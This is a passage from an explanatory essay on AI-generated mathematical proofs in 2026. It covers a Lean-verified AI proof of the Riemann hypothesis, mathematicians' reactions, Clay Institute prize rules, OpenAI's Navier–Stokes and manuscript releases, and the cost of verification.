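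In slides from May 2026, before Alpöge's proof existed, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and one of the best-known advocates of Lean, sorted formal mathematics by how well organised it is (Tao, 2026, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*). Proofs like Alpöge's belong to the lowest level, the "bare proof", which has no required structure. A bare proof establishes that a theorem is true, but other people can't easily add it to a shared library or build on its parts. Sernau's readable version looks like an attempt to move the proof to a higher level.

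### Whether a checked proof is enough

The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Others accept that it is probably correct but object to how it appeared or to what it lacks.

Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. His complaint is about an author's duty, by custom, to be able to answer readers' questions about a published proof. Alpöge could only direct people to the code. For an earlier result about the zeta function, in August, Anthropic had done more than produce a formal proof. By its account, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined Claude's work to understand it, while Claude and another employee produced the formal proof.

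Nestor Guillen, a visiting professor at New York University, was kinder and praised Alpöge for being open about what he didn't understand. Releasing the code early also let Rubinstein and others start explaining the proof at once, and they produced hundreds of pages in less than two weeks. If Alpöge had waited until he fully understood the proof, they might not have started for years.

A computer check is not enough to win the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize for a proof. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and that its rules came from "a pre-AI era". According to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, the institute has moved the hypothesis from its list of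 unsolved problems to one of "active problems". The change only means that a review can begin, although the headline describes it as recognition of a solution.

Publication and a two-year wait make sense for a proof in English, because people often find mistakes when they use a result. The wait is less clearly useful for checking a formal proof that many programs have accepted, but it would give mathematicians time to understand the argument and to decide how much credit belongs to Alpöge, to Claude and to the people whose ideas Claude combined.

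Several mathematicians say they wanted understanding all along. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that a computer is "way pickier than I am", so a proof that passes Lean's checks will very probably satisfy him. In the same interview, reproduced in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, he asked himself whether he now understood why the hypothesis was true and answered, "Not yet." Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Eugenia Cheng wrote in The Observer that such a proof was not mathematics at all, and compared it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter.

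Cheng's comparison fairly describes what mathematicians enjoy, but some of them also need to know whether a result is true. Many theorems begin with "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true". These theorems need only a correct proof of the hypothesis, so the 17 million lines were enough for that purpose.

Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED that knowing a proof exists is not the same as understanding it (interview carried by HeadTopics, *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*). Understanding it might allow people to extend the result or start a new field. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected its solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The kernel's verdict doesn't show whether the proof contains either. Rubinstein's outline hints that it does, because few people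 expected to find elliptic curves in a proof about the zeros of the zeta function.

Nine days after the announcement, before any person had understood the whole proof, the company Axiom claimed to have extended the method. If the claim holds up, AI systems can extend a proof while people are still trying to follow the original. Other mathematicians would still benefit, but they may fall further behind.

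Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft proof on the same day as Alpöge. It was more than 900 pages long, and he had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission". A person can in principle read it, but nobody could certify it in a day, and reading it properly will probably take specialists months.

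### Mathematics that arrives as prose

Much AI mathematics takes the opposite form, as papers that look finished but lack a complete formal proof. In a transcribed talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao explains why this worries him. Mathematicians never had to list everything they wanted from a proof, because a person who solved a problem would also record the difficulties and cite earlier work. Tao warns that AI tools might "decouple these goals from each other", so that a system could prove a result without recording the difficulties or citing earlier work.

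Likewise, how well a work is presented may not show whether it is correct. A clear, well-organised paper used to be some evidence that its author understood the subject, because such papers are hard to write without understanding. A language model can produce one whether or not the argument works. Alpöge's code for the Riemann proof was the reverse, messy but correct. Editors and referees have long used presentation to decide which papers deserve their time, but it is now a poor guide for AI-written work.

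The recent claims about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, show what happens when part of the evidence is missing. The prize problem is to determine whether a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blowup. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had produced a proof, with a Lean version, that a blowup can happen if an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of the problem allows such a force. Three days later the institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

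OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, summarising the BBC, reported in December that people had still not verified the result with the same confidence as the Riemann proof. A Lean version doesn't settle a question on its own if specialists haven't agreed that its statement is the right one. The Riemann hypothesis was unusual in having a statement ready.

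Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had released results on related equations. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, says that Buckmaster had Lean proofs of the three results they made public, and held back a fourth because its check hadn't finished. The pair were less strict on 20 November, when they posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force but left out a file of numerical data on which a key step depends. Even a specialist who reads the whole paper can't check it until the file appears.

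Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had used drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex, and OpenAI denied it. A record of where an AI system got its ideas would have helped to settle who deserved credit, but a formal proof lists every theorem the argument uses without recording who suggested using them.

### The October manuscripts

The largest release of this kind came on 6 October, when OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI gives 706 results, Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gives 719 manuscripts, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* gives 722. The counts may differ partly because some are of results and others are of files. Many of the manuscripts had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

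One of the best-known results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The main manuscript has 199 pages, and a companion that people edited for readability proves only the weaker bound of 11/12. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, labels the formal proof as agent-generated and unreviewed, and identifies steps in the prose argument that specialists should check. The survey repeats the reported status of each formal proof and did not run any of them.

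Alexander Dunn, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, was well placed to judge this work because it built on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed. According to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026), Dunn said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, and that he and others were still reviewing it. People had already edited that one paper, and its review was still unfinished more than two weeks after its release, whereas the certificate for Alpöge's proof took a day.

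Alpöge's proof also confirms the main conclusion about the zeta function, because if every zero in question has a real part of 1/2, none has a real part above 7/8. It doesn't confirm OpenAI's 199-page argument, which could still contain a flaw. Anyone who wants to reuse a technique from that argument still needs to know whether it works.

Mathematicians outside OpenAI have begun to formalise some of the results. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) adds one formal proof and lists others. Joris Roos formalised an estimate in harmonic analysis from a plan based on OpenAI's argument, and Juan Manfredi did the same for the main estimate in a paper about how smooth certain functions are. Kontorovich and a contributor known as LUOLINGc325 each wrote a Lean proof of the 11/12 result or its consequence for the zeta function. Others extended OpenAI's results. Sela Navot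 and Jeroen Zuiddam, for instance, extended a bound on the number of operations needed to multiply matrices to more general number systems, and *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) strengthens the 7/8 result with its own Lean code.

The list covers about seven of OpenAI's results, or 1% of the release. It is incomplete, and some of the work on it starts from OpenAI's formal proofs instead of checking them afresh. The listed work has confirmed or extended results and overturned none, but this is weak evidence about the other 99%, because people choose to formalise results that interest them and that they expect to be right. Failed attempts may also never be made public.

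The paper on the Calderón problem also shows how a label such as "has a Lean proof" can mislead. The problem is whether electrical measurements on an object's surface determine how well its interior conducts. OpenAI had published a Lean proof in this family of results, but it covered cases in which the measurements do not determine the conductivity, not the theorem that they do for a different class of materials. A reader who saw the label could easily have assumed that Lean's kernel had checked both results.

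If two specialists each spent two weeks on every one of the 706 results, the reviews would take about 60 years of work. Perhaps only a handful of people could judge some of the papers. If every result instead had a formal proof, and a specialist needed an hour to check each statement, the job would take about 18 weeks. Both figures rest on guesses about how long the checking takes, but the guesses would have to be far off for formalisation to lose its advantage.

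AI systems may be able to do most of that formalisation. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) reports a June post in which Tao said that AI was completing nearly every task in one of his Lean projects within hours. Weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both Lean and number theory had needed weeks for the same kind of task. Some of the backlog of AI mathematics could then be checked without anyone reading the proofs.

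An hour per statement is optimistic for subjects that Mathlib doesn't cover. The Riemann hypothesis needed only one statement, using terms people had already defined and tested. A newer subject may need dozens of new definitions, and if an AI system writes both the definitions and the proof, a specialist has to check each definition. Axiom faced this problem on a large scale when its agents turned the Stacks Project, an online reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into roughly 16 million lines of Lean. The result is almost as long as Alpöge's original proof, but it has no single final statement that the rest serves to prove. Its value lies in thousands of interdependent definitions and theorems, and a mistake in one definition could leave every proof that uses it valid but about the wrong objects.
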